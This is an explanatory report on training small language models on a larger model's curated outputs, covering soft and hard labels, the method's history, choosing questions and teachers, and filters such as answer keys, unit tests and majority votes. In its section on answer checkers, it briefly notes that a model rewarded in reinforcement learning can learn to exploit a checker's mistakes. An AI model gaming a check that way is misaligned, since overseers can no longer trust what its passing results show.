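# Training a small language model on a large model's curated outputs

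## What distillation on prompted outputs is

Distillation on prompted outputs is a way of training a small language model on text written by a larger one. A developer prompts the large model, called the teacher, for examples of a task done well, discards or fixes the bad ones, and trains the small model, called the student, to reproduce the examples that remain. The student receives only text from the teacher.

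A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model's vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them or more. The text the model starts from is the prompt, and what it writes in reply, including any working it shows, is the output. To write, the model picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it can produce a different output from the same prompt each time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them.

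According to *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), pretraining on a huge body of text gives a model its command of language, general knowledge and broad reasoning, and post-training then brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or holding a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training. The developer pairs prompts with target replies and adjusts an existing model's weights to make each token of the target more probable. In distillation on prompted outputs, the teacher model generates the target replies, which people may write in ordinary SFT.

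### Soft labels and hard labels

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent, and spread the rest over the other tokens in its vocabulary. That list of probabilities is a soft label. The hard label is the one token the teacher then writes, most likely "Canberra". Training on hard labels only makes the written token more probable, while training on soft labels pushes the student towards the full list, so it also learns that "Sydney" is more probable than other wrong answers.

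Hard labels carry less information per token, but a student can still learn the teacher's probabilities from enough of them. If the teacher writes "Sydney" in about one output out of twelve, a student trained on many of its outputs will drift towards the same proportion. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) shows that with unrestricted sampling, and in the limit of many samples, training on hard labels has the same objective as training on soft labels. But a real dataset has only a few outputs per prompt, and a sensible curator would delete the ones that say "Sydney".

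Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities and, in the standard methods, a vocabulary that teacher and student share. A developer can compute the probabilities if the teacher's weights are public. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its owner's interface, which gives them few probabilities or none. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. OpenAI's interface has provided a token's log probability only if the token is among the twenty most likely, according to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for its Java library. Such a soft label omits nearly all of the vocabulary, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for such settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. *Revisiting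 On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls methods that need a teacher's internals impractical for models such as GPT-5. Developers who want to learn from a closed model therefore usually have to work from its text.

One advantage of text over probabilities is that people can read it, sort it, mark it and throw parts of it away, which makes curation possible.

### The pipeline on one example

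Suppose a developer wants a maths tutor for fourteen-year-olds that runs on a school laptop. The developer collects 5,000 word problems with known answers and sets 500 aside for testing. One of the remaining 4,500 is "A shirt costs £36 after a 10 per cent discount. What did it cost before?" The answer is £40.

Next, the developer sends each question to a large model with instructions to explain every step to a fourteen-year-old and put the final answer alone on the last line. The step-by-step working in each output is called a reasoning trace. Because the model's answers vary from sample to sample, the developer draws four outputs per question, for a total of 18,000. In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this raw dataset as the union of the outputs T(dᵢ), where T is the large model, or teacher, dᵢ is the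 i-th seed question, and Jᵢ is the number of times the teacher answers it. In this example, there are 4,500 seed questions and every Jᵢ is 4.

The developer then curates the outputs, which can mean selecting, rejecting, ranking or editing them. For the shirt, one output reasons that £36 is nine tenths of the old price, divides by 0.9 and gets £40. A second adds 10 per cent to £36 and gets £39.60. A third takes 10 per cent of £36, which is £3.60, rounds that up to £4, adds it to £36 and also gets £40. A verifier, which is a program that checks an output against a known answer, a test or a format, compares each output's last line with the answer key. It removes the second output but keeps the third, which reached the right answer through faulty working. Drawing several outputs and keeping only those that pass such a check is called rejection sampling. To catch the faulty working, the developer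 needs a person to read it or a judge, which is a model prompted to rate outputs or decide whether to keep them, though either may miss the error.

The developer then fine-tunes the student on the surviving pairs of question and output. If the developer leaves the tutoring instructions out of those pairs, the aim is for the student to explain things this way without being asked. Finally, the developer tests the student on the 500 questions held back and compares it with the untrained student and the teacher. A score based on final answers will show whether the student gets more sums right, but not whether it has learned the rounding trick, because the test, like the verifier, checks only the final answer.

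### History

The older form of distillation used soft labels, which are the probabilities a large network assigns to each possible answer, and did not involve prompts. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A network can be enormous while it trains, but a service with many users needs one that runs quickly and uses little compute. They argued that the probabilities a large network assigns to wrong answers carry information that can help a smaller network generalise. For example, an image classifier will seldom mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

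Such ratios often sit among tiny probabilities, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a temperature T. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, the probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

and raising T above its normal value of 1 flattens the distribution. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way without regularisation (safeguards against overfitting), made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Then they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single bias setting, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. What it knew of 3s had reached it through the probabilities attached to other digits.

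Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended distillation from labels to whole sentences in machine translation. Matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations would require a sum with far too many terms to compute. Instead, they ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each (found with an approximate search), and trained the student on those as if people had written them. On English to German, this beat matching the teacher word by word, even though a single translation held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability in their German–English measurements. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

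West and colleagues combined prompting with curation. They prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, for everyday causes and effects, such as what a person needs before going jogging or how someone feels after an argument. This produced 6.5 million statements, and human raters accepted 78.5 per cent of a sample. The team then collected human judgments on 10,000 statements and trained a small classifier, the critic, to predict them. At its strictest setting, the critic kept 2.5 million statements, of which raters accepted 96.4 per cent. The estimated cost of the generated collection was about $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for a smaller one written by people.

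The students were copies of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. On new test events, raters accepted 73.3 per cent of GPT-3's answers, 78.4 per cent of those from a student trained on the unfiltered statements, and 87.5 per cent of those from the student trained on the strictest selection. Both students did better than GPT-3, but they were trained for this one narrow task, whereas GPT-3 is a general-purpose model. The paper describes the student as a hundred times smaller, which is true only in comparison with the largest GPT-3 model. That model wrote the events, while a cheaper version called Curie wrote the causes and effects.

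West and colleagues put the whole arrangement into one line:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x | p) · A(x).

P_L(x | p) is the probability that the teacher writes text x under prompt p, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. The student learns from the product of the two. Prompting affects P_L and filtering affects A. Because A(x) is only 0 or 1, the filter can remove outputs but can't change the relative proportions of the ones it accepts.

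Until then, prompts had been used for one task at a time. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the model write the tasks too. They started with 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 eight at a time (six from the human set and two it had generated earlier) and had it add new ones. They used simple rules to remove instructions that were too similar to existing ones and outputs that merely repeated the input. This left about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 worked examples. They checked 200 of the examples by hand and judged only 58 per cent of the outputs correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning on the set still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with human-written demonstrations. Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct. The untuned model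 tended to ramble and not stop, so much of what it lacked was format. GPT-3 was both teacher and student in this work, and no smaller model was trained.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used that procedure to train a small student. The team prompted a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with the same 175 seeds and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the resulting 52,000 examples. The data cost under $500 and the training run under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89. That result did a lot to make the method popular, but it is weaker than it looks because five of the authors did the judging, on single-turn requests such as writing emails and posts. Taori and colleagues also acknowledged that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They restricted the model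 to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

### Use in 2026

Large developers now routinely distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3, whose post-training draws on a larger teacher, and the small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its R1. Most of the newer uses it describes are on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores each token. These teachers are often no larger than the student but more specialised. A company that owns both models has access to the token probabilities this method requires.

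Prompted outputs matter most when the teacher is another company's model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and official documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that this practice had grown from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The student can be as large as this 72-billion-parameter model because the teacher doesn't have to be larger, as long as the student can learn something from it. The method has also spread to agents that operate a web browser. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) trains a 4B student on text from a closed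 teacher.

The main motive is cost. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query, because the large model answers a hard question once and the answer can be reused as training data. A small model is also faster and can run where a large one can't, such as on a phone or on a hospital's own machines, so confidential records don't have to leave the building. Within a narrow field, it may perform as well as the large model. Lu observes that small models with stronger training often outperform larger generalists in the domain they trained for.

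Adding a teacher doesn't always help much. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared students fine-tuned only on instructions and replies with students also trained to match a teacher's probabilities (soft labels). The teacher raised the average benchmark score by up to 5 percentage points with 10,000 examples, but by almost nothing with all 939,000. They attribute this to the teacher having been trained on the same examples, and a stronger teacher with broader training restored a gain of about 4 points. These experiments used soft labels, but the reasoning should also apply to training on a teacher's text.

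The rest of this report addresses two questions. The first is how much curation controls, given that a filter acts only on what it can detect and leaves everything else in the teacher's proportions. The second is what the student inherits, which could include the skill the developer wanted, the teacher's knowledge, its manner, its refusals, or habits that nobody reading the outputs would notice.

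## Choosing the teacher and prompting it for examples

A filter can only choose among the outputs it receives, so much depends on which questions the developer first chooses to ask and which model answers them. The prompt may also include standing instructions, like those for the maths tutor, which the developer removes before training. The tutor's developer started with 5,000 word problems and their answers, but many developers start with a handful of examples, or with material in the wrong form, and have to find or make their questions.

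### Where the questions come from

The questions can be ones that people wrote for exams, programming contests or internet forums. A model can also extract questions from existing documents, or invent them with little or no source material. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used all three kinds to build open training data for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

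Extracting questions from textbooks is fiddly because an exercise often depends on the text around it. For organic chemistry, the team had one of Google's Gemini models transcribe textbook pages and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, pick out the questions. A further prompt restored missing context, since an exercise about "this mineral", for example, makes no sense without a description of the mineral. Two more prompts filtered out questions that couldn't be answered from the text alone and questions unrelated to organic chemistry.

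Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with web documents written by people and had a model write an instruction that each document would answer well. The model then selected the best pairs for its own further training. Only the instructions are synthetic, so the student learns from human prose. After two rounds, their LLaMA model beat every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

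The early template for invented questions is the Self-Instruct loop. Wang and colleagues define a task t as an instruction Iₜ with one or more pairs of input X and output Y, and they want a model M for which M(Iₜ, X) = Y. The input can be empty. "Write an essay about school safety" needs none, though one could also split it into "write an essay about the following topic" and the input "school safety". The loop grows a pool of human-written tasks by showing the model a few and asking for more. Two steps then turn each new instruction into a full task:

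1. Ask the model whether the instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a fixed set of possible answers. The prompt includes 12 instructions that are and 19 that aren't.
2. Have the model write worked examples. Usually it writes an input and then the output. For classification it can write the label first and then an input to match, since starting from inputs tends to produce examples of mostly one label.

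The tasks that survive filtering join the pool, and the loop repeats. Because later prompts include some of the model's own instructions, the pool can drift away from its human seeds and towards whatever the model writes most readily. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes a variant that works against this drift. The model first lists topics, a program removes the duplicates, and the model then writes instructions of a specified type for each topic.

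### Which questions work best

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on recipes of this kind. In each, they changed one stage of the pipeline, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in maths, programming and science. They judged this number of examples large enough to give a signal and small enough to afford. They used the best option from each stage when testing the next. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, even for questions that already had them, except in experiments about the choice of teacher. The team also removed training questions that resembled test questions. In a trial with 3,092 planted copies and paraphrases, their check missed 12.

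The choice of questions made a large difference even when the teacher, the student and the number of examples were fixed. The best of 27 sources of programming questions led to an average score of 38.8, and the worst to 21.6. Yet none of the three kinds of source was reliably better than the others. A student trained on model-written maths questions scored 58.8 on the maths benchmarks, and one trained on questions from human competitions scored 58.5. The two best science sources were a physics forum and chemistry questions from textbooks.

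The team next combined the top one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources while keeping the total at 31,600. For programming, the average peaked at 41.3 with two sources and fell to 36.4 with sixteen. Maths and science also did best with one or two sources. Each added source ranked below the ones already in the mix, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, but it does show that the added variety didn't make up for weaker questions.

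Selecting harder questions helped. For programming, the best filter was to have GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and keep the hardest. For maths and science, it worked better to have a small model answer every question and keep those with the longest answers. In maths and programming, the best filter added between 4 and 6 points over a random choice. Even a small model can give informative difficulty ratings. DeepSeek-R1 solved over 75 per cent of the maths questions that GPT-4o-mini rated easiest and under 57 per cent of those it rated hardest.

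A developer can also ask the teacher the same question repeatedly. In a dataset of 31,600 examples, sixteen answers per question leave room for fewer than 2,000 distinct questions. On science questions with exact duplicates removed, the student still averaged 36.2 with sixteen answers per question, compared with 35.0 with one, a difference not far above the noise. In maths, four answers per question worked best. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen for every subject anyway, because it turns a limited stock of good questions into sixteen times as many examples, and larger datasets kept producing better students.

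They left out answer filtering, which had brought no significant gain, and built a final set of 850,000 maths, 250,000 programming and 100,000 science examples. The student trained on this set, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3 per cent on AIME 2025 (an American high-school maths contest), 51.7 on recent problems from LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and 53.7 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). Before training, it had scored 8.0, 16.3 and 24.6. Its average over twelve benchmarks rose from 24.0 to 55.3, compared with 42.9 for the 7B student that DeepSeek itself had distilled from R1.

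There are two reasons for caution about the recipe. The team chose winners by their average over all subjects, so a programming dataset could win by raising science scores, and that gain may disappear once science questions are added. Two programming datasets alone gave GPQA scores of 47.3 and 36.7, but when the team mixed each with science questions, both students scored 52.7. The skill students learn is also brittle. An earlier 32B model from the project solved some versions of a simple word problem nearly every time and another version almost never, although all required the same reasoning.

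### Why a better model can be a worse teacher

OpenThoughts is often cited as evidence that the strongest model available is not always the best teacher. It got better students from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, than from DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 itself scores slightly higher (65.3 against 64.2 over the twelve benchmarks). Switching from R1 to QwQ raised the student's average by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with maths questions.

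The individual scores make this look less paradoxical. DeepSeek-R1's lead comes from science, where it beats QwQ by 9 points on GPQA Diamond and 22 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. QwQ equals or beats it on every maths benchmark. Science is also the subject where switching to QwQ did not produce the best student. So in each subject, the better model may well have been the better teacher.

A third candidate, Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus, better illustrates how poorly a model's own score can predict its value as a teacher. The table shows average scores on the three maths benchmarks that Guha and colleagues used in these experiments. The untrained student averaged about 46.

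| Teacher | Teacher's own maths score | Score of the student trained on its maths answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.2 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.1 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 85.4 | 49.0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but a 4-point gap between teachers became a gap of more than 22 points between their students. Phi-4-reasoning-plus could solve the problems, but the student learned almost nothing from its written solutions.

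In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ruled out mistakes in the training data as an explanation by keeping only the questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly. They trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each teacher's answers, and a teacher's accuracy still didn't consistently predict its student's. The differences between these teachers must therefore lie in how they write correct answers.

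Their proposal is to pick, for each question, a correct answer that the current student can absorb with little change to its weights. Computing that change exactly for every candidate would be too expensive, so they estimate it from a single pass through the student:

S = (1 − λ) · d_A² · ‖μ_A‖² + λ · d_A · d_Q · (μ_A · μ_Q).

Here d_A and d_Q measure how improbable the answer and the question are under the student, averaged per token. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are averages of the student's internal representations of those tokens, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An answer scores higher if the student gives it low probability, and higher still if its tokens have similar representations, because the weight changes from those tokens then tend to add up instead of cancelling. The method ranks the candidates, samples from the lowest-scoring group, trains the student on the samples,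 and ranks the candidates again with the updated student.

This method beat seven other ways of choosing when the maths answers came from 30 teachers and the open-ended answers from one. The 7B student averaged 60.3 over six benchmarks, against 56.8 with the runner-up. These results only compare ways of choosing, and the absolute scores are less impressive. After training on the selected answers, the 7B student scored 69.9 on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, while Guha and colleagues measured the same model at 70.8 before any training, on a sample of 500 MATH problems. The test set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the method's advantage may be that it harmed the student's performance less than the other methods did.

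A simpler rule is to pick the answers to which the student already assigns the highest probability. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal Is in the Steps*, found that this works when all the answers come from one teacher. A student trained on the least probable third of QwQ's answers scored 0.320 on average, below the 0.353 it scored before training. Training on the most probable third raised its score to 0.382. The rule failed when they compared answers from different teachers. Another teacher, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers with the highest average probability but produced the worst students, while QwQ produced the best.

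The trouble is that a long trace becomes easier to predict as it repeats itself. In one example, the teacher reached the answer 177 three times. The student gave the final 7 a probability of 16 per cent the first time, 90 per cent the second and 99.99 per cent the third. By then it was only copying, but the average over the whole trace counts the repetition as a good fit. Just and colleagues therefore split a trace y into p steps and score each one with only the question x and the previous k steps in view:

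LALP(y | x) = (1/p) · Σᵢ [average log probability of the tokens in step i, given x and steps i−k to i−1].

Local average log probability (LALP) ranked the three teachers in the order of their students' results, and 200 questions were enough to get that order. This is modest evidence, since three teachers can be ordered in only six ways. A test on individual questions gives stronger evidence. For each of 817 questions, the team chose one answer from the three teachers' correct answers, then trained a 32B student on the chosen answers. The student averaged 0.651 with random choice, 0.632 with whole-trace probability and 0.726 with LALP. Training on every answer from QwQ, the best single teacher, gave 0.719, so picking the right teacher was enough to get most of the benefit. As the paper notes, LALP can still rank a trace highly if an early step is wrong and the later ones follow from it correctly.

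The best choice of teacher and trace length also depends on the student's size. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers, and often learn more from shorter, simpler reasoning. Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either alone. Long traces seem to help more at 7B. When Guha and colleagues removed all traces over 2,048 tokens from a set of 12,000 traces, the student's average on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 34.2, although part of that loss must come from having fewer examples. Cutting the passages where the teacher reconsiders its work shortened the traces from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the score fell to 26.3.

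Researchers call this mismatch between teacher and student a capacity gap. The most systematic account of it is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), in which Busbridge and colleagues at Apple fitted equations that predict a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and its teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, beyond which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. They attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on size. Their students learned to match the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) during pretraining, so the equations can't be used to predict the turning point for a student fine-tuned on text, but the general finding that a better teacher can produce a worse student agrees with the results above.

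A student can also score higher than its teacher. Guha and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to classify 2,000 opinions of the US Supreme Court as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and kept the answers that agreed with the majority. R1 was right 73.9 per cent of the time. A 7B student trained on the answers they kept was right 81.9 per cent of the time, up from 27.1 per cent before training.

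### Letting the student guide the questions

A developer who generates the whole dataset in advance will pay for many examples of things the student can already do. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, generate it in rounds instead. In each round, the student answers the seed questions, and a program selects the 1,000 questions whose answers the student gave the least probability, a sign of uncertainty. The teacher, usually GPT-4o, writes a new question modelled on each of these seeds and answers it with full working. The student is then reset to its original weights and trained on all the examples generated so far.

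On four reasoning datasets, each with a different student of 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing seeds at random took 33 to 100 per cent more examples to match the best selection method. This range slightly overstates the benefit of selection, because the best method varied and a developer wouldn't know it in advance. Selecting seeds by uncertainty was the most reliable method overall and did about as well as having the teacher judge the student's answers, which uses far more of the teacher's time. Picking the seeds that the student got wrong is more direct but requires an answer key, so Kessler and colleagues tested it separately.

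Seeds that are hard for the student lead to harder new questions on average, but a single hard seed doesn't reliably lead to a hard question because the teacher may simplify it in rewriting.

He and colleagues steer by topic. They have the teacher divide a subject into small topics, test both models on each, and compute the gap

Δ(k) = (P_T(k) − P_S(k)) / P_T(k),

where P_T(k) and P_S(k) are the teacher's and the student's scores on topic k. If the teacher gets 90 per cent of percentage problems right and the student 54, the gap is 0.4, which is above their threshold of 0.3. Topics with large gaps get priority, especially if other topics depend on them. The student moves on once it reaches 90 per cent of the teacher's score on every topic in the current stage, and until then the teacher writes remedial examples. He and colleagues report gains of 19.2 per cent on MATH and 22.3 per cent on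 HumanEval, a programming test, over earlier distillation methods. A relative gap does hide one kind of weakness. If the teacher scores 20 per cent on a topic and the student 18, the gap is only 0.1 and the topic never qualifies, though both models are bad at it.

### What generation costs

In OpenThoughts, each set of 31,600 answers cost about $300 through DeepSeek's paid API, or roughly one cent per example. Generating the final 1.2 million answers with QwQ took 22,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Training the student on them took 25,000 hours on A100s, which are older and slower, so generating the data probably took more computing than training on it.

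In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity used at each stage, with a 32B teacher and 1B, 7B and 13B students, all from the open OLMo-2 family. Generating the answers took 10.6 kilowatt-hours. Training on them took 5.35 kilowatt-hours for the 1B student, 16.6 for the 7B and 28.65 for the 13B. Generation therefore used about two thirds of the total for the smallest student and about a quarter for the largest. Allowing longer replies improved quality, but energy use rose faster than quality did.

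The alternative was to train on the answers that came with the datasets. That took slightly more energy per student, because training on the teacher's outputs converged sooner. The saving can repay the cost of generation if enough training runs share the same outputs. The number needed is

N* = E_teacher / (E_baseline − E_distilled),

where E_teacher is the energy for generation and the other two terms are the energy for one training run on the original answers and on the teacher's. This gives about 11 runs for the 1B student and 6 for the 7B. For the 13B student the paper prints 23, but its own measurements give about 2.4, so the decimal point has probably gone missing.

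The 7B student also performed better when it trained on the original answers, keeping 90 per cent of the teacher's performance, compared with 79 per cent when it trained on the teacher's outputs. But two of the three datasets, OpenR1-Math and Open-R1's Codeforces set, already contain reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the baseline had help that the accounting leaves out. When datasets like these are available, a developer's cheapest source of examples is a stronger teacher's output that someone else has already paid for and published.

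## Ways of curating the outputs and what each one misses

West and colleagues multiplied the teacher's probability of writing a text by 1 if their critic accepted it and by 0 if it didn't. Many filters are less decisive than that. A judge may pass an output on one run and reject the same output on the next, so a more general formula uses a(x, y), the chance that the filter accepts output y to question x. The kept data then follow

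q(y | x) ∝ p_T(y | x) · a(x, y),

where p_T(y | x) is the teacher's probability of writing y in reply to x.

A filter can only select from outputs the teacher produces. If the teacher never explains a discount with a number line, no filter can add such an explanation to the dataset. A filter also preserves the relative proportions of any two kinds of output it accepts equally often. For example, if the teacher opens nine in ten explanations by complimenting the question and the filter checks only the arithmetic, about nine in ten of the kept explanations will also open with a compliment. Traces of the generating prompt and habits no reader would notice persist in the same way, unless they affect what the filter accepts.

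The formula covers one question at a time. Summing p_T · a over all outputs to a question gives that question's acceptance rate. If every question gets the same number of samples, questions with low acceptance rates, which tend to be the hard ones, end up as a smaller share of the dataset.

### What filtering does to hard questions

In this example, the teacher writes 8 outputs for each of 1,000 questions. It is right 90 per cent of the time on the easy half of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the hard half, which gives 3,600 correct outputs on easy questions and 400 on hard ones. The table compares a perfect answer check, used in two ways, with a judge that passes 95 per cent of correct outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones.

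| Rule | Outputs kept | From hard questions | Correct overall | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct output | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 100% | 100% |
| Keep one correct output per question | 785 | 285 (36%) | 100% | 100% |
| Keep whatever the judge passes | 4,600 | 1,100 (24%) | 83% | 35% |

Keeping every correct output reduces the share of hard questions from half of the data to a tenth. Keeping one correct output per question restores much of the balance but discards four fifths of the examples. Eight attempts at a hard question have a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, chance of producing at least one correct output, so about 215 hard questions are still missing from the data.

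The judge keeps more outputs from the hard questions, but most of them are wrong. It passes 95 per cent of correct outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones. On an easy question, where 90 per cent of the outputs are correct before filtering, about 98 per cent of those it keeps are correct. On a hard question, where only 10 per cent are correct before filtering, the share rises to about 35 per cent. Drawing more samples doesn't change these shares. For the hard part of the data to be 90 per cent correct, the judge could pass only about 1.2 per cent of wrong outputs while still passing 95 per cent of correct ones.

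*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the skew in MetaMathQA, a popular training set built by rejection sampling on competition problems. Problems at the hardest of five difficulty levels were the largest group in the original set but supplied only 10.5 per cent of the kept answers. For 51.1 per cent of those problems, MetaMathQA had no new correct answer.

One method is to keep sampling until each problem has 40 correct answers, or until the number of correct answers is proportional to the problem's difficulty, with a cap on attempts. Given more than 100 tries at each problem in a test set, a 7B model could solve 90 per cent of them at least once. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar scheme that gives a question 2, 10 or 100 attempts according to its difficulty. Repeated sampling soon takes a lot of compute, since at a success rate of 10 per cent, 40 correct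 answers take about 400 attempts. It also needs a check that almost never accepts a wrong answer, because otherwise the extra attempts mostly add errors.

### Format rules and duplicate removal

The simplest filters check only the form of the text. A program might require a final answer on the last line, set a maximum length, or reject outputs in the wrong language. These rules catch broken outputs but don't check whether the content is correct. The tutor's £39.60 answer to the shirt problem would pass all of them, and many faulty outputs passed filters like these in Self-Instruct.

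Duplicate removal compares each text with the rest and deletes those above some similarity threshold. It doesn't quite fit the formula, because whether an output is kept depends on what else is in the set. This means it can reduce how often the teacher's common phrasings appear, for example by keeping only one copy of a phrasing that turns up 500 times. But because it compares wording, it may treat two problems as duplicates when one says "before" where the other says "after", even though they need different arithmetic. It may also miss a repeated problem if the names and objects have changed.

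### Answer keys and unit tests

Answer matching extracts the final answer from each output, standardizes its format and compares it with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers and their errors. The studies concern reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for outputs that pass and can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes. The teacher can't learn to do this when a fixed set of its outputs is filtered, but the checker still makes its ordinary errors.

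In mathematics, at least 99 per cent of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers. The reasons are often trivial. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples in which the answer key has "f(x) = 2 x" and the model writes "f(x)=2x", or the key has "+∞" and the model writes "∞". The settings also matter. In one audit covered by the survey, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the key.

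Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers, especially lists and phrases, so even a developer with plenty of outputs ends up with too few examples from subjects where such answers are common. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2 per cent of them, and a model trained for the task accepted 78.7 per cent. Some of that gap may come from Gemini accepting wrong answers, but the gap is so large that they probably don't explain most of it.

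When the answer key is wrong, a filter that checks outputs against it keeps the ones that repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in the programming test HumanEval, and annotation errors in 62 per cent of a sample of database questions.

For code, the developer runs each program against unit tests, which supply inputs and check the outputs. The usual failure is that a short list of tests lets faulty programs through. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. But added tests can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

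Neither method checks the reasoning steps, which is how the rounding trick passed the tutor's verifier. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a model's medical reasoning step by step, before and after distillation. A filter on final answers would have kept every trace for the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. In those traces, 22.1 per cent of the original model's steps and 37.5 per cent of the distilled model's were faulty, excluding steps that the audit marked as uncertain.

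### Majority votes and answer consistency

Model-written questions come without a reliable answer key. A common substitute is to have the teacher answer each question several times, take the most frequent answer as correct, and drop the question if too few samples agree. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition called answer consistency. The model that writes a question also works out a target answer. It then answers the finished question several times, and the question is kept only if the majority answer matches the target. From 5,000 model-written questions, a 50 per cent vote kept 4,034 and answer consistency kept 2,926. The target and the majority answer come from the same model, so a wrong answer will pass if the same misconception produces it both times.

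Voting fails when the teacher's most likely answer is wrong. In the worked example, the right answer would get five or more of the eight votes on about one in 2,300 hard questions. How many hard questions pass the vote depends on how often the teacher repeats the same wrong answer, but nearly all that pass will have a wrong answer.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers from each of two small models to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Among the questions with the strongest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6 per cent for Llama-3-8B, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. The probability Qwen assigned to its chosen option also did not separate right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Samples that disagreed with the majority typically had probabilities just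 as high as those that agreed.

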